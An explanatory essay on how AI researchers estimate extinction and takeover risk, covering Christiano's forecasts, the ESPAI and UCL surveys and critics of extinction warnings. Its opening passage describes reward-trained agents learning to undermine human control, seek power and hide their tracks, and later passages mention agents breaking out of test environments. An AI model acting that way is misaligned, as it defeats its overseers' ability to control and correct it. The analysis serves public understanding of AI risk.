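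The other half of Christiano's argument is about what such systems would try to do. Companies train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Christiano worries that an agent trained to get as much reward as it can might learn to undermine human control, seek power and cover its tracks. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than a theoretical possibility. Hinton assumes that a capable agent will pursue control because control is useful. Christiano partly fills a gap in that argument by pointing to a training method that can reward cheating whenever it goes unnoticed.

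Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician, doubts that AI can keep improving itself without people. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that AI systems have improved parts of their own machinery, including algorithms used to train them, but he sees no demonstration of improvement that sustains itself. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but cannot get them to keep one another going. This is a strong objection to anyone who is certain that an intelligence explosion is coming. It is a weaker objection to Christiano, who in a footnote put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, because something that nobody has demonstrated can easily have a 15% chance of happening. Christiano added that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates, and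 that the numbers roughly conveyed how big he thought the problem was.

Two months later he sounded more worried. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he said that the risk of an AI takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Constantin (2026) reported this as *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, but Christiano's wording was less precise. Even his September estimate of 4% was proportionally nearer to 10% than to 1%, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He had probably raised his estimate, though it is unclear by how much. He cited several developments that had changed his view, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

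In the same interview, he said he thought the risk was "significantly more" than 10% if developers moved as fast as they could, without precautions that would slow them down substantially. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slowed. He was speaking as a private citizen, and OpenAI's board has not adopted any of these numbers.

### How the companies responded

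Huamani reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about Coxon, and Anthropic at first issued no corporate reply. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Both companies had paused some evaluations after the summer's break-outs while they added monitoring.

But neither had stopped building more capable models. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written two days earlier that an all-out race "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. He favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules.

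Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed, though both companies released new models that September. OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one, according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Reuters also found that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it sold shares to the public. That warning is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks, because American law requires companies to disclose risks to investors and gives them strong reason to mention even remote ones.

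### Why the insiders' numbers cannot be averaged

Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected videos in which current and former AI lab employees explained their fears, and Reuters reported on them. In one, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast".

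In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Christiano's estimate, which is higher, as a 50% chance of a disastrous end if people press ahead as fast as they can. The wording is Mowshowitz's own, and he doesn't say when the disaster would come.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Time span | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
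| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | First-hand: his post |
| Paul Christiano, September | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year and three years | None: "all-things-considered" | First-hand: his statement |
| Paul Christiano, November | "More like" 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year | None stated | First-hand: interview transcript |
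| Paul Christiano, November | "Significantly more" than 10% | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | First-hand: interview transcript |
| Paul Christiano, November | 50% | Things "end disastrously" | None stated | Developers press ahead as fast as possible | Secondary only: paraphrase by Mowshowitz |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None reported | None reported | Secondary only: Reuters on his video, in The Jerusalem Post |

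These estimates can't be meaningfully averaged because they cover different events. Hubinger and Nanda were estimating extinction, while Christiano's three-year estimate of 15% was for a loss of control after which, he wrote, most people could die. He might give a lower figure for extinction alone. Hubinger and Nanda also gave only minimums, and "over 10%" could mean 11% or 60%.

Nor can a reader convert the figures to a common period. If Christiano's 4% for the first year applied equally to each of the next two, the risk over three years would be:

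1 − 0.96³ = 11.5%

He said 15%, so he must have expected the later years to be more dangerous than the first. If the risk continued at 4% a year for a decade, the total would be 34%, over three times Hubinger's minimum. However, Christiano might expect the risk to fall sharply if people get through the first few years and learn to align superintelligence. The statement does not include a ten-year figure, and the other two figures aren't enough to calculate one.

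The assumptions about regulation and restraint make at least as much difference. Imagine two researchers who agree that the risk is 20% if companies race and 3% if governments make them slow down. One thinks a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening and the other thinks it has an 80% chance:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 3% = 16.6%

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 3% = 6.4%

The two researchers disagree only about politics, though the first sounds far more worried about AI. Hubinger did not say what he assumed about governments, so nobody can tell how much of his 10% reflects his view of Congress rather than the technology.

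People also confuse forecasts of AI capability with estimates of the probability that people lose control or die. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is one such capability forecast. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo, the forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, gives a better than even chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, his opponent in that discussion, puts the chance at around 20%.

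### Leaving and staying

Coxon left the industry and urged other researchers to ask whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway". Hubinger, who thinks AI has more than a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a decade, still works at Anthropic.

Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. This is close to what Hinton called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done it. The argument is better for a company than it was for Hinton, since a careful company that drops out may leave the lead to a careless one. But every company can say the same about its rivals, and they can't all be the most responsible. If several of them are wrong about that, they are speeding up the race without making it safer.

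Irving told Reuters that the companies are "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem", and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Christiano also believes that developers can do a lot on their own to improve matters, by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risks. He said he joined the board because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

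Another reason to stay, which Pachocki and others at both companies have given, is the hope that more capable models will work out how to make their successors safe. According to Patel, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he too has some hope that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. This plan would be uncomfortable to rely on, because people would have to trust the systems' safety research before they could reliably tell whether the systems themselves were safe.

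Whether a researcher should resign also depends on the job. When an alignment researcher leaves, the company keeps training models with one fewer person trying to make them safe, unless it finds an equally good replacement. A pretraining researcher who stays makes the models more capable, which leaves less time to get alignment working. Coxon could therefore be right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, even if they agreed on the danger.

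## What the largest survey series on extinction risk found

Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano all volunteered their opinions, so their statements can't show how many other researchers agree. A survey can also reach people who would never post their views. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013, published as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). They questioned four groups, including people who attended conferences on human-level AI and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs by 2040. The mean date was 2081 because some respondents chose dates centuries away. Respondents put the chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. That figure is hard to use as an estimate of existential risk because "bad" includes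 many outcomes short of extinction. People who go to conferences on human-level AI also probably take it more seriously than most researchers do.

### Whom AI Impacts asked

By contrast, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, invites people to its ESPAI surveys because they have recently published at leading AI venues, whatever they work on. Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, not in journals. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

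Katja Grace has led every round of the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of the 2023 answers. A peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published under the same title in October 2025, also covers the 2022 round.

For the 2022 round, the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 responded. In 2023 they collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of those people, 2,778 (15%) took the survey.

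The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which made it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views on risk. To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team ran a pilot that offered $50, or the same amount for charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the payment gave even researchers with no interest in the future of AI a reason to fill it in.

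The change from two venues to six doesn't seem to have distorted comparisons between rounds by bringing in people with different opinions. Grace and colleagues compared the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample and found very similar views.

How people come to take a survey can greatly affect its results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll that adapted one of ESPAI's questions for the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. Slight changes to the wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but the biggest reason is probably that people who attend an event on existential risk are already worried about it.

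To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of its questions. Everyone got a general question about the long-run impact of advanced AI, and later one of three versions of a question about extinction. Because chance decided who saw which version, the three groups should have similar opinions, and any large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

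Random assignment has also caused a misunderstanding. Only 655 people, about a quarter of the sample, answered the version that asked about the next hundred years, which can look as though everyone else refused to answer. Katja Grace explained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the others had received a different version. The three groups add up to nearly the whole sample:

1,321 + 661 + 655 = 2,637, or 95% of 2,778

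### Four ways of asking

For the general question, respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which ESPAI defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", with two milder outcomes and a neutral one in between.

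Each extinction question called for a single probability and did not require respondents to assume HLMI. The broad version covered "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the broad version.

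Grace and colleagues obtained these answers in October 2023:

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: "extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Broad: AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control: inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year: AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

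In the text of both versions of the paper, the last column is described in one place as the share giving "greater than" 10% and elsewhere as the share giving at least 10%. "At least" must be correct, because if 51% of the loss-of-control group had answered more than 10%, the group's median would have been above 10%, not 10%.

These results are good evidence that concern reaches well beyond Hinton, Bengio and a few people at Anthropic. On the general question, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Most of them were not publicly known for worrying about AI and had not resigned from a job over it.

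However, respondents disagreed too much for the medians to represent a settled view in the field. On the broad question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Since no answer could be below zero, at least a quarter of respondents must have given 19% or more. Another quarter gave 5% or less, and possibly zero.

The general question produced a lower mean than the other three, even though it assumes that HLMI arrives and "extremely bad" could include disasters other than extinction or disempowerment. The format may explain the difference, because respondents who gave the worst outcome a high probability had to give the other four less. One in ten respondents still gave the worst outcome 25% or more.

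### Why loss of control scored higher

The median answer was 5% to the broad question, about extinction from AI advances, and 10% to the loss-of-control question, about extinction from people's inability to control AI. Logically, the loss-of-control probability can't be higher, because every catastrophe that counts under that question also counts under the broad one. The broad question also covers other catastrophes, such as a war fought with AI-designed weapons that people control perfectly.

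Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The medians also exaggerate how differently the two groups answered. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many answers were exactly 5% or exactly 10%. The share giving at least 10% was 47% on the broad question and 51% on the loss-of-control question. Because only the second share was above half, the median was 5% on the broad question and 10% on the loss-of-control question.

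The means give a better idea of the gap, which was 3.2 points. Chance alone could produce some difference between two random groups. The respondents' answers had standard deviations, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean, of 23 and 26 points. From these and the group sizes one can calculate how big a difference to expect from luck:

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2 points

The actual gap is about 2.7 times this. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 round, with far fewer respondents, also had medians of 5% and 10% and a gap in the same direction. The wording almost certainly had an effect, though a modest one.

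The most likely explanation is the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a story that includes a cause to be more probable than the outcome alone, though each added detail can only make it less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described the fallacy, found in the early 1980s that professional forecasters thought a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with America was more likely than a break in relations for any reason. Similarly, respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to think of a route to extinction themselves, while the loss-of-control question describes one.

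Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely catastrophe would be if people were unable to control advanced AI. That probability could reasonably be higher than their answer to the broad question.

Either way, the 10% is not good evidence that researchers consider loss of control the most dangerous AI risk. The broad question is a better source for their median estimate of the total risk, though 5% and 10% can also be treated as a rough range.

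The hundred-year question is also narrower than the broad one, and its estimates were lower, as they should be. The mean was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% for the broad question, and a smaller share of respondents gave at least 10%. Taken literally, the two means imply that respondents expected nearly nine-tenths of the total risk to fall within a century, but different people answered the two questions, and some of those asked the broad one may have had the coming century in mind anyway.

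### Optimists who see a danger

On the general question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists put at least a 5% chance on an extremely good one.

The optimists in fact make up most of the people who see a serious risk. Multiplying the two percentages gives their share of the whole sample:

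68% × 48% ≈ 33%

In all, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. More than half of them (33% of all respondents) were optimists, who expected AI to do more good than harm. Dividing researchers into optimists and doomers misrepresents this group, because a person can consistently expect a technology to do more good than harm and still think it has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in catastrophe. Most people who choose to have a risky operation think about their chances in a similar way.

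Respondents' citation counts and years of experience made little difference to their estimates. Among those whose work had at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, as did 56% of those with at least 10,000 citations. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their current field. Samuel Marks had the impression that more senior people at Anthropic worried more. The survey shows no such pattern across the field, though seniority at one frontier lab is very different from a high citation count.

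Estimates differed more by region. On the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues found a median of 10% among respondents who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia, compared with 5% among those who had done them in North America and Europe. The median was 5% for people in industry and for those in universities. So the concern extends beyond California and beyond the staff of companies that profit from talk of powerful AI.

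The median estimate was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also spend more time thinking about them, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

### What respondents thought of the arguments

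Some of the other questions concern the reasons Hinton and Christiano give for alarm. One group of respondents read a short argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and so speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022.

Respondents were more cautious about dates. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after HLMI arrived, and a 60% chance that it would be thirty years after. Christiano thinks six months of automated research might be enough to reach superintelligence. The typical ESPAI respondent in 2023 considered that pace possible but unlikely.

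Respondents were also more doubtful than Hinton that machines would seek control. AI Impacts listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each one. Taking "actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer fell below an even chance, while 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Respondents had no consensus on power-seeking, but many evidently expected surprising behaviour without expecting machines to seek control.

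Another question summarised an argument by Stuart Russell, whose book Bengio had read without acting on it. Russell warns that an advanced AI will do exactly what people tell it to, even if they meant something else. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. These answers would make sense if they believed the danger was real but distant, as Hinton and Bengio did for years.

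When asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, more respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information (86%) than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh of eleven for extreme concern. The question didn't separate how likely a scenario was from how bad it would be, so the ranking can't show which scenarios respondents thought more likely. Fifty-five percent said people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

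### What changed between 2016 and 2023

| Result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely good" impact, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| "Extremely bad" impact, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" impact, mean | Not given | 14% | 9% |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | Not given | 48% | 38% |
| Broad extinction question, median and mean | Not asked | 5% and 15.7% | 5% and 16.2% |
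| Loss-of-control question, median and mean | Not asked | 10% and 20.5% | 10% and 19.4% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Grace and colleagues collected the 2022 answers between June and August, before ChatGPT existed, and the 2023 answers almost a year after its launch. In between, GPT-4 came out, Bengio changed his mind and Hinton left Google. Respondents' date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

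The mean for the same outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The mean for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so respondents moved away from both extremes and towards the middle. Answers to the questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment hardly changed. Those answers should have fallen too if researchers had become a third less worried, so the drop from 14% to 9% is weak evidence that they found ChatGPT reassuring.

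Only 149 people answered the broad extinction question in 2022, so the estimate for that year is rough. The true mean could have risen or fallen by three or four points without the survey detecting it. The figures do rule out a sudden change of mind across the whole field like Hinton's and Bengio's.

Opinion shifted more between 2016 and 2022, when researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extremely good outcome halved, though they apparently became no more inclined to expect a disaster. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% to 68% over the same period.

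The steady 5% may also partly reflect AI Impacts' methods. In 2019 a different team, Zhang and colleagues, surveyed 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML using the same five outcomes. According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. That is not negligible for a disaster on the scale of human extinction, but it is less than half of what ESPAI found in 2016 and 2022. People guessing at small probabilities can easily say 2% on one occasion and 5% on another.

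The survey team calculated the dates for HLMI by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaging the curves. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this the researchers' "median estimate", but it is the median of the averaged curve, which may differ from the median of the researchers' individual estimates.

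Some respondents were asked about machines taking over every occupation instead of every task, and their answers put the 50% point in 2116 rather than 2047. These dates are so far apart that neither deserves much weight.

### The missing 2024 results

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 but has not published the results. In July 2025, forum user AlexChalk asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Grace replied that they "should be out soon". On October 31, 2025, she wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ that they were "coming soon", and that wording was still there in June 2026. *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a bet on the 2024 median on the prediction site Manifold, had its deadline extended because there were no published results to settle it.

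The latest ESPAI figures are researchers' views from October 2023. The respondents had not seen the advances of 2024 to 2026, including AI agents breaking out of test environments and the hundreds of mathematical results that helped change Christiano's mind in 2026. They expected it to be about 22 years before AI could routinely prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals.

The same people might give higher probabilities today, but the median didn't rise after ChatGPT and GPT-4, when many people would have expected it to. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can want a slowdown for many reasons, so that result doesn't replace an up-to-date estimate of extinction risk.

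### Quoting the figures correctly

In 2023, between about two-fifths and half of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI. The share was 51% of 661 respondents, or about 340 people, on the loss-of-control question, and between 38% and 47% on the other three. The common claim that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% is closest to the loss-of-control result, but it omits "at least" and severe disempowerment. The claim first had some basis in 2022, when only 162 people answered that question.

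The 5% figure is a median probability, so it is also wrong to say that 5% of researchers expect extinction. If 5% were certain of extinction and the rest ruled it out, the median would be zero. Most respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and very few thought it more likely than not. Only one in ten gave it 25% or more on the general question, so at most one in ten can have given it more than 50%.

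A median is also not a verdict on which everyone agreed. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributed to "over 1,500" researchers the view that superhuman AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction. The website probably got its number from the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome 5% or more:

58% × 2,704 ≈ 1,570

If so, these people did not all hold the same view. Some answered 5% and others 50%. The story leaves out the remaining respondents, roughly 1,100 people, who answered less than 5%.

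The mean can mislead when it appears without the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers estimate a mean 14.4% risk of extinction within 100 years. Although it uses the word "mean", a reader who doesn't know that the median was 5% will take 14.4% for a typical answer, when 59% of respondents to that question gave less than 10%. The figure also heads a list of famous people's estimates that includes Christiano's 46%, which covers much more than an AI takeover. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the median, the mean, the number of respondents and the full wording of the question it borrowed.

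Nearly everyone shortens "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction", including Grace and colleagues in one of their section headings. AI Impacts acknowledges that this can be misleading. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind, and Grace suspects that extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability respondents gave.

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

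## The case that the alarm misrepresents researchers

ESPAI asked researchers to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that many of them might never have brought up themselves. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers to say in their own words what worried them, about 3% named existential risk. Critics of the extinction warnings can cite this as evidence that a few famous people have given the public a false idea of the field. Some go further and argue that talk of extinction does harm, or that the danger is imaginary.

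O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analysed the answers in detail in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), which followed the UCL team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

### What researchers wrote when nobody suggested an answer

The UCL team started from 43,325 AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 different authors. In June 2024 the team emailed a random 99,516 of them, offering no payment, and received 4,260 usable responses from at least 92 countries. About three-quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The survey reached a wider range of people than ESPAI, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

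The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew 3,718 answers. The team first tried software that sorts texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. An answer that mentioned several worries could go into as many as three categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Here are the eight most common categories, followed by three that bear on existential risk:

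| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use (deliberate harm) | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with about 126 answers. Some respondents explicitly rejected it. One, who feared what criminals, armies and companies would do with AI, wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". Another complained that people treat AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers come mainly from how people use it.

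The ranking depends partly on where the team drew the lines. A person who writes that AI may escape human control could well have extinction in mind, but the answer would probably count under alignment and control. Adding up the three categories at the bottom of the table gives:

3.4% + 4.0% + 1.0% = 8.4%

That is the upper limit for the three categories combined, because some answers may appear in more than one. At that limit, they would rank just behind misinformation. But merging related categories also raises the totals for other worries. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI, so the main finding still holds.

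Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, points out that the boundary between malicious use and existential risk is vague. She sorted most of the answers and found that few respondents who wrote about misuse explained what kind they meant. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus would have been classed under malicious use, though ESPAI's broad question counts that as a route to extinction.

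The answers also varied with how powerful respondents expected AI to become. Just over half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable. Even in this group, only 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed.

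As Tech Brew noted in *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, those expectations date from the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Later progress has counted against the respondents who worried about hype. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the next 18 months of progress and found that most people, including AI experts, had expected too little.

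### More hopeful than the public

According to Tech Brew, 54% of the UCL respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 28% of the public thought the risks were greater.

The gap was even wider on whether AI could do any good. Fewer than 1% of researchers said it could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. This is roughly what one would expect, since few people build a career on a technology they think is useless. The comparison is inexact because the researchers came from around the world, although those in the UK gave similar answers to the rest.

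Researchers and the public agreed much more closely about harms. Given a list of possible negative effects, 77% of researchers chose misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime. The public had the same top three. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while researchers' was less social contact.

So the researchers did not harbor a dread of AI that the public lacked. But people who view AI favorably overall can still have serious fears about it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. ESPAI found the same mixture among its optimistic respondents.

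### How 3% and 5% can both be right

The UCL figure of 3% and ESPAI's median of 5% measure different things. The first is the share of people in the UCL study who named existential risk as their greatest worry, while the second is the median probability that people surveyed by AI Impacts gave to a catastrophe.

Suppose a machine translation researcher thinks AI will probably do a great deal of good. She also thinks there is a 5% chance that it will eventually cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, and she is almost certain that fake videos will distort her country's next election. If AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, she answers 5%. If the UCL team asks what one thing worries her most, she writes "fake videos", which the team classifies as misinformation. If she is asked to weigh benefits against risks, she joins the 54% who say the benefits are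 greater.

The share of researchers in the UCL survey who put existential risk first can't be worked out from ESPAI's median estimate of that risk, or vice versa. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% but was more concerned about something else, ESPAI's median would be 5% and the UCL figure would be zero. If 3 researchers in 100 were certain of extinction and put it first, while the other 97 ruled it out, the UCL figure would be 3% and ESPAI's median would be zero.

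The answer in Karanam's headline, "Our survey suggests not", overstates the result. The survey shows that existential risk is rarely a researcher's *main* concern. Researchers who had to choose one main concern could still be worried about existential risk.

An alarmed colleague might tell the translation researcher that her priorities don't fit her own estimate. If the whole 5% were a chance of extinction, it would mean an average of about 400 million deaths in a population of 8 billion, far more than fake videos are likely to cause. She could reply that her 5% is a guess about a distant event, while she can see the videos now and may be able to do something about them. Both positions are reasonable, and the surveys don't show which is right. The UCL survey measured what researchers worry about but not whether they should worry about something else.

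O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI, by asking for a probability, treats researchers as if their expertise let them see the future, and hides how uncertain they are. That is a fair criticism of how people use ESPAI's medians. But an open question can't distinguish a researcher who gives extinction a 20% chance from one who has never thought about it, if both worry more about jobs. AI Impacts has since announced results from its 2024 round under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The rest of the title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which is very different from describing it as a normal technology.

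Two older polls used other wordings. Julian Michael and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In mid-2022, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In September 2023, Axios published a poll of 213 computer science professors at American universities, run with Generation Lab and Syracuse University. About one in five said AI would definitely stay under human control.

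"Plausible" could mean a 1% chance or a 40% chance, and a professor who won't say "definitely" may still think control is very likely. Both polls are too old to describe opinion today. But the first took place before ChatGPT came out and before Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, so the founders' publicity did not cause the concern that at least a third of these language researchers expressed.

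### Harms that have already happened

Some critics object to extinction talk mainly because it draws attention away from other problems. The best known are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social effects of AI, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2021 they and two co-authors described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together according to probability without grasping their meaning. They warned that the models would absorb prejudices from the web and that people would mistake fluent text for understanding.

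In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied that the letter focused on imaginary machine minds and neglected what companies were already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. On this view, blaming a future machine excuses the people who build and sell today's machines.

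Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued alongside LeCun against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto that June. She thinks existential risk is too speculative to set priorities by, and that dwelling on it distracts from harms such as bias and disinformation. She has also questioned whether a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity but lack the common sense to understand what people meant by a goal they gave it. That is a good reply to stories in which a machine misunderstands its instructions, but it doesn't address Christiano's worry that a system could understand what people want and still have learned to pursue something else.

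The argument resurfaced at NeurIPS in December 2025. Landymore summarises a report in The Atlantic by Alex Reisner, who observed that Bengio talked about how powerful AIs might sway public opinion in the future but did not mention that fake videos were already doing so, or seriously address the mental health problems that chatbots were causing. At the same conference, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" When someone in the audience objected that researchers already knew about immediate risks such as chatbot addiction, she replied, "I don't really see these discussions." She said she kept seeing people debate mass unemployment versus human extinction.

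The UCL answers suggest that ordinary researchers do discuss, or at least worry about, the technology's tangible problems. Reisner also wrote that many developers think about these problems, while the public conversation, including what the most prominent developers contribute to it, is about imagined ones. If he is right, the prominent developers give outsiders a misleading impression of what people in the field care about.

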